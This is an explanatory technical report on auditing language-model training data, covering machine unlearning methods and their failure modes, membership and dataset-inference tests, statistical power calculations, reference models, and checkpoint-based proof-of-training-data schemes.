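Other methods redirect internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for a text. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model to shift the numbers in a chosen layer in an unrelated direction on the forget set, while keeping them roughly unchanged on other text. The later layers then have little useful information about the removed material.

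A developer can also edit selected weights. Selective Synaptic Dampening, for example, uses gradients to estimate which weights matter much more for the forget set than for the rest of the data, then shrinks them. But few weights matter for only one set of documents.

### Hubble's unlearning test

Most unlearning benchmarks fine-tune a model on some texts and then try to remove them. With the Hubble models, Wei and colleagues could test the removal of text from pretraining, where they knew how often each passage had appeared. They used the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, and tested it with invented biographies and passages from little-read books.

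They divided the texts into three groups. Half of the texts that the model had seen 256 times were to be removed, and the other half were to stay. The model had never trained on the third group. All three came from the same sources, so a method had to be precise to remove one group without affecting the others. They measured log-likelihood for the book passages and checked whether the model could pick the correct continuation for the biographies.

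An ideal method would bring the removed texts down to the level of the clean Hubble model, which trained on none of the inserted texts, and change nothing else. The researchers searched over many settings of RMU, a related method called Representation Rerouting, and SatImp, which weights tokens differently when it raises the loss.

All three methods brought results on the removed texts closer to the clean model's level, but they also worsened results on the texts meant to be kept and on unseen texts. None reached the target, though SatImp came closest.

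In the main test, the unlearning methods used general Wikipedia text as the material to preserve, so they had no examples of the neighbours they were supposed to leave intact. When the researchers used those neighbours as the material to preserve instead, the pattern stayed the same, and RMU and Representation Rerouting did worse.

Texts with 256 copies left some of the strongest traces in the Hubble models, so they needed a large correction. A document seen once needs a far smaller one, about 0.02 nats per token on average in the OLMo 2 experiment. This makes precision harder, because a method that shifts all similar documents by 0.1 nats per token would have a side effect about five times as large as the trace it was meant to remove.

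### Damage that an auditor can see

The difference from a reference model's log-likelihood is normally slightly positive for members. Overshooting pushes it below zero.

Suppose the average difference is −0.15 nats per token on the suspect laboratory protocols, −0.06 on unused protocols of the same kind, and 0.00 on other chemistry texts (invented numbers). If the suspect protocols score consistently lower than comparable texts, this separates the groups just as consistently higher scores would, since an AUC of 0.1 separates two groups as well as an AUC of 0.9. A test that flags only high scores would miss the difference.

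The gap between suspect and unused protocols matters most here. A general weakness on protocols could mean only that the reference model trained on more of them, or that the developer filtered the subject out of the training data to comply with a rule. Neither would explain why the model does worst on one particular set of documents.

A gap in a model's abilities can have a lawful explanation, however. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, although, as Gulati and Wunder note, it does not define how to test a trained model for what remains. An author or publisher may have asked for particular works to be removed. Developers also use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge that a model learned from permitted sources. A gap is therefore a reason to ask the developer what they removed and why.

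### Does a failed membership test show forgetting?

Researchers often check unlearning by running a membership test on the forget set. If the test no longer distinguishes those examples from non-members, they count the data as forgotten.

A test can't show that unlearning worked if it was too weak to detect the data before unlearning. For example, a plain log-likelihood test did little better than guessing on documents that OLMo 2 had seen once. A developer could run that test without unlearning anything and report that the model had forgotten those documents.

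Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *SMI* that even a good membership test is the wrong tool for checking unlearning. A tester builds the test from members and non-members, but then applies it to unlearned examples, which may resemble neither. An unlearned example can have different features (the network's internal numbers for it) from one that the model never trained on. The test still has to put it in one of the two categories, so a result of "non-member" may only mean that the example doesn't look much like a member.

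They support this with a bound on the error that a test makes on unlearned examples:

error ≤ error on the examples used to build the test + statistical error + √(D/2).

D measures how badly the unlearned examples match the examples used to build the test. Each kind of feature has a ratio, which is its frequency in the examples used to build the test divided by its frequency in the unlearned examples. D is the logarithm of the largest ratio.

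The bound limits how large the error can be, but the error can be small even when the limit is high. It therefore doesn't prove, as Sun and colleagues say it does, that the mismatch is unavoidable and leads to overoptimistic verdicts. The last term can be large even when unlearning has worked perfectly, because the unlearned examples then look exactly like non-members, while half of the building data is members. If some feature is nine times as common among members as among non-members, the largest ratio is at least (9 + 1)/2 = 5, D is at least 1.61, and the last term is at least 0.90. The bound then allows nearly every verdict to be wrong, although the test is exactly as accurate on the unlearned examples as on ordinary non-members.

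The proof also needs a correct yes-or-no answer to whether each unlearned example is a member. After exact retraining, the answer is no for every removed example. After approximate unlearning, Wang and colleagues argue, membership is a matter of degree. The argument in *SMI* therefore plausibly explains how tests can mislead after approximate unlearning, but the mathematics doesn't show how often they do.

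The paper's own method estimates what share of the unlearned examples resemble non-members, by modelling their features as a mixture:

features of unlearned examples ≈ (1 − ρ) × features of members + ρ × features of non-members.

A ρ of 100% would mean complete forgetting. But examples in a third region of feature space are not a mixture of the other two, which is hard to reconcile with the argument for ρ. The researchers acknowledge that the mixture assumption can fail, and that deliberate manipulation can make the estimate useless.

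The method was tested only on image classifiers, using three collections of small pictures. For networks retrained without the forget set, the correct value of ρ was 100%, and the better version of the method estimated 90% to 94%. This was usually closer than the membership tests, but an auditor who took it literally would wrongly tell a developer who had retrained honestly that 6% to 10% of the data remained. For three approximate unlearning methods, the estimates ranged from 33% to 78%, but there was no independent measure to check them against. The method also requires access to the network's features and at least 20 examples per category.

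### Different tests give different verdicts

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared a range of membership tests on image classifiers. In one part, they removed a "forget set" from the training data, either one category of image or a random 5%, 10% or 50% of the data, and retrained the network without it. They then checked whether each test could identify the forget set as part of the original network's training data but not the retrained network's.

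The tests' average accuracy ranged from 52%, little better than chance, to 91%. LiRA, a well-known test based on reference models, did very well when a whole category was removed. When a random 5% of the images was removed instead, LiRA correctly identified 97% of them as training data for the original network, but it also identified about 70% of them as training data for the network retrained without them. An auditor relying on LiRA would have wrongly accused a developer who had properly retrained the network.

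They then compared two approximate methods, SalUn and SFR-on, by how closely test results on the unlearned network matched those on the retrained one. Which method came closer depended on the test. On the stronger tests, SFR-on generally came closer for the smaller removals, and SalUn did when half the data was removed.

These networks were badly overfitted. Most of the experiments used a network that classified 99.98% of its training images correctly but only 62% of new ones, which makes training examples far easier to recognise than they are in a language model that sees most documents once. The accuracy figures therefore don't carry over to language models, but it is still worth trying a test on a retrained model first, and Gulati and Wunder show why in language models.

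They fine-tuned two models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 texts for six passes, then repeated the fine-tuning with 200 of those texts deleted. They scored each text by dividing its loss under the model being tested by its loss under the base model. They then measured how well this score distinguished the deleted texts from others never used in fine-tuning. On scientific abstracts, the retrained models gave AUCs of about 0.47, which is close to chance, as expected for models fine-tuned on neither group. On short book excerpts, the AUCs were 0.122 and 0.257, so the scores of the two groups differed considerably even though the retrained models had been fine-tuned on neither.

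The comparison excerpts skewed the result because they came from a different pool of books. Fine-tuning on 800 excerpts from one pool probably also made the other excerpts in that pool more predictable, including the 200 deleted ones. When the researchers compared the deleted excerpts with unused ones from the same pool, the AUC for the larger model rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They ran this check on only one of the two models, and only after seeing the problem. A check before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem, because the AUC on the book excerpts was then about 0.46.

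With a valid comparison in place, the researchers tested three approximate methods on the abstracts: gradient ascent, NPO, and a method called SCRUB that trains a copy of the model to differ from the original on the forget set only. Each result had to meet three conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Membership | AUC between 0.45 and 0.55 |
| Targeted change | At least half of the rise in loss on the deleted texts that retraining causes, with at most a fifth as much change on the retained texts |
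| Usefulness | Perplexity (e raised to the loss) at most 10% higher |

Retraining met all three criteria in each of three runs. None of the approximate methods did at any tested setting. At four of seven strengths of gradient ascent, the average AUC was within the accepted range, but perplexity on the retained texts had risen at least twelvefold, and at worst by a factor of 49 million. Gradient ascent had damaged the model so badly that the membership test could no longer detect the deleted texts.

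The experiment covers small models, light fine-tuning and at most 100 unlearning updates, so other settings may work better. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a wider test of eleven methods, three model sizes and two benchmarks. No method combined good forgetting, preserved abilities and low leakage with evidence of deletion that a user could check.

### Bringing removed content back with a little training

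If unlearning only suppresses content, a little further training may restore it. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) applied gradient ascent to the open model Yi-6B, and the model's accuracy on the targeted material fell from 78.9% to zero. Brief retraining raised it to 78.2%. Cleverly worded prompts and prompts with worked examples recovered almost nothing, so an auditor who could only prompt the model would have concluded that the material was gone.

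Such a result needs a comparison with a model that never trained on the material, because that model might learn it quickly too. The evidence is stronger if training on one thing brings back another. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), an early study of this effect, tested a simple case in which a model learned the name "Anthony Mark" and then unlearned it until it never produced the pair. Retraining the model on "Anthony" alone, for between 7 and 17 steps, also made "Mark" more probable.

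Later work found the same on more realistic material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) formalises the comparison: fine-tuning on harmless data should not bring the removed content back in a retrained model, but it tends to in an unlearned one. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a few relevant samples fully restored knowledge removed by representation misdirection, while irrelevant samples did not. Training on biology also brought back some of the removed cybersecurity knowledge.

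Some methods are better at keeping removed knowledge from returning. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) removed facts on five topics from a model, then retrained it on two of them. The model correctly answered 3 of 60 questions on the other three topics after 200 steps of retraining, and 9 of 60 after 1,000. Retraining on 10 of 20 questions from a single topic recovered one of the other 10. A competing method, designed to resist this kind of recovery, scored up to 58% in a similar test. But unlearning with *BLADE* (2026), a newer method that did very well on a standard benchmark, weakened after one pass of retraining on the forget set itself.

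An auditor with the weights could use the same idea by fine-tuning a copy on half of the suspect protocols and checking whether the other half became more probable than unused protocols of the same kind. The comparison is needed because training on any protocols makes all of them more probable. The published experiments mostly measure whether the model can answer questions again, and it may have learned the facts from other documents, so their recovery rates don't show how often particular texts would be detected.

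Even a clear recovery shows only that the content was once in the model and was not fully removed. If a person had asked for deletion, this would be evidence that the request was carried out poorly. To show that the developer broke a rule against training on the data, the auditor would also have to show that the rule applied at the time of training.

### Rounding the weights

Removed content can also return without any training. Developers often quantise a model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision, to make it cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantisation could restore supposedly unlearned knowledge.

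*QUAIL* (2026) explains the mechanism. Rounding to N bits divides the range of a weight into steps of size

Δ = (largest weight − smallest weight) / 2^N.

If unlearning moves a weight by much less than Δ, the old and new values usually round to the same number. Suppose the weights lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and unlearning moves each of them by 0.001. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.0625, and only about 1.6% of the weights (0.001/0.0625) would round to a different value, so the 4-bit version of the unlearned model would be almost the same as the 4-bit version of the original. At 8 bits, Δ is about 0.004, and about a quarter of the weights would round to a different value.

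Whether rounding a model's weights restores unlearned data depends on the unlearning method. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* reports that rounding Yi-6B to 4 bits after gradient ascent restored nothing. With *KUDA* (2026), which changes the model's internal representations, most of the forgetting remained at both 8 and 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding made the model somewhat worse in general. Larger changes to the weights are more likely to survive rounding, but they risk more damage to the model's other abilities.

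The check takes little compute for anyone who has the weights. Rounding normally makes a model slightly worse at everything, so if it makes the model better at one set of documents, the most likely explanation is that someone suppressed them. A negative result is only weak evidence that nothing was suppressed, because the check misses some unlearning methods. As with retraining, a positive result may mean only that the developer handled a deletion request badly.

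### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh network

In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one (the teacher). A student that starts from random weights should therefore learn little of the content that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer appears in the teacher's outputs.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested this by trying to remove Korean from models trained on Korean and English, and some of the arithmetic from models trained on arithmetic and English. The researchers applied three unlearning methods and distilled each resulting model (the teacher) into a fresh network (the student). They then retrained the teachers, the students and models trained only on filtered data to see how quickly each learned the missing ability. The students learned it more slowly than their teachers and behaved more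 like the models trained on filtered data.

Training the student took as many updates as the original pretraining, so it saved little computation over starting again. The student also processed the same pretraining texts as the teacher, including the Korean ones, while learning to match the teacher's altered predictions. It therefore isn't quite a model that never saw the data. Slow relearning of a language or of arithmetic doesn't show that a membership test would fail to detect single documents.

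An auditor who gets a clean result on a released model that was distilled may learn little about its teacher. If a rule covers every model a developer trains, the teacher needs an audit too. But developers routinely distil models to make them smaller and cheaper to run, so a distilled model is no reason for suspicion.

### Recognising that a model has been through unlearning

Unlearning can leave signs even in answers unrelated to the removed material. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell original language models from ones that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU or NPO. The classifier used either the models' written answers or their activations, the internal numbers just before the final output step.

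It could identify unlearned models with more than 90% accuracy, even on unrelated questions, and larger models were easier to recognise. Activations worked better than text, particularly on unrelated questions. When the signs weren't visible in the last layer, the researchers could find them in earlier ones.

The classifier was trained on pairs of original and unlearned models, which an outside auditor won't usually have for the model under investigation. However, Chen and colleagues report that a classifier trained on one model's activations transferred well to other models, at least for RMU. Accuracy measured on equal numbers of original and unlearned models can still mislead when unlearned models are rare. If one model in 20 has been through unlearning, and the classifier is right 90% of the time about both original and unlearned models, only about a third of the models it flags will have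 been through unlearning.

Finding out what a developer removed is a separate task. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, study how well someone can identify the unlearned data even when the model no longer reveals its content. The task is much easier with copies of the model from before and after unlearning. Gulati and Wunder compared such copies in their fine-tuning experiment and could tell deleted from retained texts with AUCs above 0.99, even though the later copy came from exact retraining. But they project that if only one text in 101 had been deleted, 37% to 79% of the flagged texts would be correctly identified as deleted.

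Exact retraining makes the new model look as if it never trained on the data, but someone who kept the old model can still detect the change by comparing the two. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* treats this as a privacy risk, because the comparison can expose the data that a person asked the developer to remove. An auditor who requests both copies should therefore protect them as carefully as the deleted data. The comparison reveals that a deletion took place, but a developer who complied with a lawful request would produce the same evidence.

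## How many documents does it take to detect a faded trace?

A trace too faint to identify one document can still show that a model was trained on a whole dataset. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the test that used the twin as its reference model caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Yet Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 members, each paired with a similar unused document, would be enough to detect training on the collection four times out of five. The number needed rises quickly as the trace fades or the reference model gets worse, and no number is enough if the comparison documents are unsuitable.

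### One document or twenty

Even with the twin, verdicts on single documents were unreliable. If 0.2% of the suspected documents were members, more than 99% of flags would be wrong. Dividing each document's score by an estimate of its own noise raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8%. Also setting a separate threshold for each source raised it to 31.4%, but the rate for arXiv papers was still only 12.5%.

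The researchers then drew random groups of members and non-members and compared their average scores. The AUC rose from 0.767 for single documents to 0.949 for groups of ten and 0.990 for groups of twenty.

### Power and effect size

Matched pairs give a simple way to calculate how many documents an auditor needs. In each pair, the auditor subtracts the score of the unused document from the score of the suspect one. If the developer used neither, these differences should average zero. If the developer used the suspect documents, they average some positive number μ, with individual differences scattered around it with standard deviation s. The effect size is

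d = μ / s.

In the OLMo 2 experiment, μ was 0.0221 nats per token and s was 0.0309, so d was about 0.71.

A test can flag a collection the developer never used, or miss one they did use. The significance level, here 5%, caps the chance of a false flag. Power is the chance of flagging a collection the developer used, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

The average of n differences has a standard deviation of s/√n. If there was no training on the collection, this average exceeds 1.645 × s/√n only 5% of the time, so the auditor sets the threshold there. If there was, the average varies around μ, and it exceeds the threshold 80% of the time when μ lies another 0.842 × s/√n above it. That requires

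μ = (1.645 + 0.842) × s/√n, and therefore n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / d)².

The formula gives these numbers for a trace that fades while s stays the same:

| Share of the trace left | Effect size d | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 13 |
| Half | 0.355 | 50 |
| A fifth | 0.142 | 307 |
| A tenth | 0.071 | 1,227 |

The number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the remaining trace, so halving the trace quadruples the number of pairs. A stricter significance level increases it much less. At a 5% level, the test falsely flags one clean collection in twenty, which is too many for a serious accusation. Lowering the level to 0.1% raises the critical value from 1.645 to 3.09 and the number of pairs in the first row from 13 to 31.

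### What the formula leaves out

The assumption that s stays the same is often wrong. After supervised fine-tuning, 70% of the average effect in OLMo 2 remained, so the inverse-square rule gives 26 pairs. But the scatter had also shrunk, so d was still 0.65 and 15 pairs would have been enough. By the end of reinforcement learning, 89% of the effect remained but the scatter had grown. The rule gives 16 pairs, but the measured d of 0.55 requires 21. An auditor should therefore estimate d for the finished model, if possible, instead of how much of the trace has faded.

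The formula also assumes that the developer used every document in the collection. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, extend it to a developer who used only a share α:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / (α × d))².

Using a fifth of the documents has the same effect on n as losing four fifths of the trace. If both happen, n rises from 13 pairs to about 7,700.

Detection can also be harder when an auditor has a different version of a document from the one the developer trained on, which may easily happen. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers as text extracted from their LaTeX source files, then scored the same papers as text extracted from the PDFs. The effect on the PDF text was 35% as large, with a 95% interval of 10% to 53%. With the same scatter, an effect of that size would raise the requirement from 13 pairs to about 100, although the wide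 interval makes this estimate rough.

The formula treats the average as normally distributed, which can be a poor approximation when n is small. Banaei and colleagues checked their result by repeatedly drawing 13 pairs from the data, and the test detected training in 81% of the draws. The formula was less accurate for Shihab and colleagues, who continued pretraining small open models on half of a set of texts and kept the other half as non-members. It gave too few documents in all nine combinations of model and text that passed their checks on the comparison, and the actual power was between 1% and 74% instead of 80%.

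Simulating the planned test on documents of known status gave better results. In eight of the nine cases, it produced a sample size with a power of about 79% to 92%. In the ninth, the simulated power never reached 80%, so the simulation produced no sample size. The formula had given 22 documents for that case, but the test's real power with 22 was 1%. An auditor should therefore treat 13 as a rough planning figure and simulate the test before relying on it.

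### After further training

Pooling many documents can keep a signal overwhelming even after much of it has faded. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) tested this with watermarked text, in which the owner hides a statistical pattern before publishing. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a watermarked dataset, then trained it further on 2.94 million samples of other text. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong if the model had not trained on the dataset, rose from 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶.

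The p-value's change of 58 orders of magnitude exaggerates how much signal was lost. If the test statistic is roughly normal, the two p-values correspond to about 20.6 and 12.5 standard deviations above chance. By that measure, about 61% of the signal remained, and the test would need 2.7 times as much text to be as conclusive as before. The experiment shows that a strong collection signal can survive further training, but watermarked fine-tuning data is an easy case, and watermarking helps only owners who marked their text in advance.

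### How good the reference model has to be

Banaei and colleagues repeated the calculation with two other reference models. One came from the Allen Institute's rerun of mid-training with the same data in a different random order. The other was the published checkpoint from just before mid-training.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Effect size d | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact twin | 0.767 | 0.71 | 13 |
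| Rerun with another random order | 0.745 | 0.68 | 14 |
| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 0.27 | 87 |

Data order hardly matters because it adds little noise. On documents that neither run had used, the difference between two runs with different orders had a standard deviation of 0.0075 nats per token, compared with a scatter of 0.0309 between pairs. The earlier checkpoint lacks all 50 billion tokens of mid-training, which changed the model's predictions by different amounts on different documents. All of this variation ends up in the score.

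Making the exact twin requires the developer's data, random seed and starting checkpoint, and the computing power to repeat the training stage. Only the developer, or an auditor with the full training record and a large budget, could do this. An outsider could do the rerun if the developer has published the recipe and the data, as the Allen Institute did. For a closed model, the auditor would have to guess the data mixture, so the figure of 14 pairs is a best case.

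The earlier checkpoint is the most realistic of the three, since many developers release a base model alongside the finished assistant. It works only if the model first trained on the suspect documents after that checkpoint. If the base model had already trained on them, subtracting its score would remove part of the trace along with the noise.

Hayes and colleagues found that adding more reference models brings diminishing returns. The data used to train them can matter more than their number. In an earlier experiment on a fine-tuned language model, Mattern and colleagues identified 18.9% of members at a 1% false positive rate when the reference model had trained on text from the same source, but only 4.9% when it had trained on similar text from another source.

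An auditor who sees only the model's answers could still use reference models. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, train one set with the suspect data and another without it, then check which set the suspect model's answers resemble more. But to test for prohibited material this way, the auditor would have to train models on that material.

### When unused documents look used

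The gravest errors come from the comparison documents. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the lift that unused documents got from related training data varied a good deal by source:

| Source | Average gain of unused documents (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.0421 |
| Wikipedia | 0.0107 |
| StackExchange | 0.0066 |

ArXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted text, which probably explains why they gained most, although hardware and software differences between the two runs may also have contributed.

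Unused arXiv papers score higher than unused StackExchange posts by 0.0421 − 0.0066 = 0.0355 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that a real exposure added. When Banaei and colleagues ran this comparison with 13 papers, the test wrongly identified them as members in over 99.9% of trials.

More documents make this worse. If b is the part of the average difference that comes from poor matching, the test statistic has an expected value of roughly

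√n × (μ + b) / s.

Even when μ is zero, this grows with n, so any mismatch will eventually produce a significant result. Matched non-members avoid this problem because they get the same lift.

Researchers learned how close the match has to be after they used collection tests outside the laboratory. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard collection test for language models. The test computes many different membership scores for each text, uses half the texts to learn which scores are informative, and runs a significance test on the other half. On the Pythia models, about 1,000 passages were enough to tell training data from held-out data of the same kind, with no false positives.

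Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied this test and two others to 25 models, most of them post-trained. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. For three OLMo 2 assistants, dataset inference wrongly indicated training on MMLU and DROP, two benchmarks that the developer had used only for evaluation. The test compared each benchmark's training questions with its test questions, and the two sets probably differed in difficulty or style.

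The overall count of correct results can also be misleading. A competing method got 13 results right on the OLMo 2 assistants, but 12 of them were for data the models had not trained on, so a test that never flagged anything would have done almost as well.

Even texts by the same author may differ too much for a reliable comparison. Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, randomly divided a blogger's posts into three groups and fine-tuned a model on one. They then tested an unseen group, using the third for comparison. The test falsely detected training every time. The p-value was 0.002 with 5 excerpts per post and below 0.001 with 10 or more.

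Zhao and colleagues attribute this to small differences in topic and wording between posts. The way the test counts evidence may have made the problem worse, because 25 excerpts from one post share a subject and a style and so carry much less independent information than 25 separate posts. Shihab and colleagues therefore count independent source documents and treat near-duplicates as one, so 13 chapters of the same book would not count as 13 documents.

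### Finding non-members that match

Random selection gives the best-matched comparison set. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) describes setting aside a random part of a dataset before training and keeping it from the developer. An owner who expects to need an audit could do the same before releasing a collection, but not after all of it is in circulation.

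Zhao and colleagues instead train a text generator on the suspect documents and use its output as non-members. Because generated text differs from human writing, they also measure how well a classifier can separate the two without the suspect model. They count only the improvement from adding that model's scores as evidence. The method needs a lot of text. When Zarzecki and colleagues gave it 2,000 documents per dataset, it was right in 12 of 32 cases. With a generator trained on nearly all the available text, it was right in 23.

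*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) corrects for poor matching between members and non-members by estimating, from the text alone, how likely each document is to be a member. The correction only accounts for differences that the estimate captures. If the two groups hardly overlap, as with arXiv papers and StackExchange posts, few documents can be compared.

Even a good match can mislead, because a developer may have trained on a permitted document that closely resembles a barred one. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) therefore distinguishes whether the exact record was in the training data from whether any of its near-duplicates was. A threshold set on models trained on neither doesn't control false positives for a model trained only on the near-duplicate. If a rule bars particular files, the auditor has to rule out permitted copies,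 but if it bars the content, a near-copy may itself be a violation.

### What a null result means

A test that finds no evidence of training may have been too weak to detect it. Zarzecki and colleagues ran dataset inference on seven medical models that had trained on MedQA-USMLE, a set of exam questions, and it missed the training in all seven. An auditor who didn't know what the models had trained on could have concluded that none of them had seen the questions.

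Before testing, the auditor can calculate the smallest trace that would give 80% power. These are the limits for the OLMo 2 figures, as a share of the average effect of one exposure at the end of mid-training:

| Pairs tested | With the exact twin | With the earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 97% | more than one full exposure |
| 100 | 35% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 11% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 4% | 9% |

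A null result from 100 pairs and the earlier checkpoint would be weak evidence even against recent exposure, and almost no evidence against exposure whose trace had faded to a fifth of its original strength.

European data-protection authorities face a similar problem when a developer claims that a model reveals nothing about individuals. In their draft guidelines of July 2026, they call for testing but do not explain how to validate a test. Brännvall and colleagues propose reporting each test's detection limit (the smallest leak it would reliably find), bias and uncertainty.

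In one example, a test wrongly flags one record in 1,000, and an examiner applies it to 1,000 training records. One flag is expected by chance, so the result is significant only if there are four or more. If the test detects every record that has left a trace, its detection limit is about 7 such records. If it detects only one in ten, the limit rises to about 68. The examiner can't know which limit applies without trying the test on cases with a known answer, for example by placing marked records in the training data and counting how many the test flags.

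Once the results are in, the auditor can state what they rule out. Suppose 100 suspect protocols score an average of 0.001 nats per token above their matched partners, with a scatter of 0.031 (invented numbers). The upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is

0.001 + 1.645 × 0.031/√100 = 0.0061.

This is about 28% of the average effect of one exposure in OLMo 2. If the suspect model responds to training the same way, the result is good evidence that the developer did not recently train on all 100 protocols. The developer could still have trained on a quarter of them, or on all of them early enough for three quarters of the trace to have faded.

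## What can an auditor learn from the training record?

An auditor who has the training record can test its checkpoints as well as the finished model. A checkpoint saved soon after the developer used a document shows the document's trace near its peak. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the finished model retained only 21% of the measured peak trace of early documents. If scores vary equally at both points, a test of the finished model needs about 23 times as many documents as a test at the peak.

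All this depends on the record being true, so much of the research is about checking the record itself.

### Comparing successive versions

The peak is brief. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) plots the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on text it saw once. The loss fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 in the first 25 updates, then rose to between 2.50 and 2.55 and stayed there for the rest of the 200 updates shown. It was lowest slightly after the exposure, probably because the optimiser has momentum, which carries part of each update into the next ones. This is a single plot, and the drop is much larger than the average effects in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, so it is better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the size of the effect.

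The last checkpoint before the exposure can also serve as the reference model. The closer together the two checkpoints are, the less else has changed between them.

This comparison also shows when the model was exposed to the documents, because the effect jumps between the checkpoints just before and after the exposure. The date matters if a rule took effect partway through training, because using the same documents before then may have been lawful.

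Without the full record, an auditor can compare two released versions in the same way, but less precisely, because more training separates them. Either way, the auditor needs similar documents that were not used in training.

### The memorisation score

In 2023, Choi and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure they call proof-of-training-data. The developer hands over the training record, including the code, and the auditor has to establish that the record is faithful and unique. It is faithful if the stated training produces the checkpoints in the record. It is unique if the developer could not have found a different dataset such that honest training on it would produce the same weights.

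The basic measurement is the memorisation score of a document d at a checkpoint W:

score(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts at W − loss on d at W.

Suppose a developer states that they used a certain protocol between checkpoints 10 and 11 (invented numbers):

| Checkpoint | Average loss on held-out texts | Loss on the protocol | Memorisation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.500 | 2.480 | 0.020 |
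| 11 | 2.495 | 2.380 | 0.115 |
| 18 | 2.450 | 2.395 | 0.055 |

The score of 0.020 at checkpoint 10 only means that the protocol is slightly easier to predict than the average text. The jump of 0.095 between checkpoints 10 and 11 is better evidence, because the protocol's own difficulty cancels out. By checkpoint 18 the loss on the protocol has barely risen, but the score has fallen by more than half, mostly because the model has become better at predicting the held-out texts.

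Choi and colleagues tested this on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, with a checkpoint every 1,000 updates. For each segment of the data, the average score was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on that segment, then gradually declined. They could detect this pattern using 1% of the documents, and sometimes using 0.1%.

The pattern was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. It was hard to see in the last checkpoints of Pythia's 70-million-parameter model but still clear in those of the 1-billion-parameter model. These models are small by current standards, but the improvement with size suggests the method would work on larger ones.

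To check the declared order of the data, the auditor finds the median jump among documents from the whole run. If the developer really used a segment just before a given checkpoint, more than half of its documents should jump by more than that median at that checkpoint. If the order is false, each document has an even chance of doing so, and the probability that at least 600 of 1,000 sampled documents would exceed the median is less than one in a billion.

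### Fixing the data and their order in advance

A developer who could choose the starting weights or the order of the data freely might construct a false history that ends in the right weights. Choi and colleagues remove that freedom with hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit of the file. The developer hashes every document and computes

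seed = H(H(document 1), H(document 2), …, H(document n), r),

where H is the hash function and r is a random number that the developer picks. The seed determines the starting weights, the order of the documents and which texts the developer holds out.

If the developer later replaces one barred document with a harmless one, the seed changes, which changes the whole data order and the starting weights, so the checkpoints no longer fit the declared data. The developer also can't design documents to steer the weights towards a chosen result, because they must settle on the data before they know what the weights will be at any point.

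The support for this is partly informal. Choi and colleagues argue that finding another starting point that leads to the same final weights would take an impractical number of attempts, but they don't prove it for real networks. The scheme also doesn't prevent a developer from mixing in a second, undeclared dataset.

### Documents declared but not used, and used but not declared

A developer who trained on barred data might declare harmless documents in its place, so that the total amount of data looks right. Choi and colleagues estimate how many declared documents the developer can have skipped. They take the jumps in score for held-out texts and find the level below which the lowest 10% lie. Few documents that the developer really used should fall below it. If the developer skipped a share κ of the declared documents, those behave like held-out texts, so at least κ × 10% of all the declared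 documents fall below. Turned round, this gives

κ ≤ share of declared documents below the level / 10%.

If 2% fall below, the developer skipped at most 20%. On GPT-2, this upper estimate consistently separated complete segments from those missing as little as 5% of their data. On the smallest Pythia model, the estimate was too loose to be useful. A high estimate doesn't prove that data is missing, but the auditor can use it to choose which segments to examine.

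Undeclared additions are harder to find. Choi and colleagues write that the memorisation score can't detect them, because the auditor doesn't know which documents to test. That is true of unknown material, but an auditor looking for a particular barred collection can score those documents at every checkpoint, whether or not the developer listed them. Choi and colleagues did not try this. The auditor would also need unused documents of the same kind for comparison, because the held-out texts from the developer's own dataset would be a poor match.

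An auditor who doesn't know what data might have been added can look for segments in which the weights moved unusually far. Choi and colleagues added either 50% more web text or 5% computer code to one of GPT-2's 18 segments, and the change in the weights stood out. Retraining the segment on the declared data then gave weights clearly different from the reported ones. Chips introduce small random differences, so even an honestly reported segment won't match exactly. The auditor therefore divides the distance between the retrained and reported weights by the distance the weights travelled during the segment, and accepts the segment if the result is small.

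The statistical checks use as little as 1.3% of the original training compute. They need losses for four samples, each containing 1% of the data, and computing a loss takes about a third as much compute as a training step (4 × 1% × ⅓). Retraining one of the 18 GPT-2 segments would add nearly 6%.

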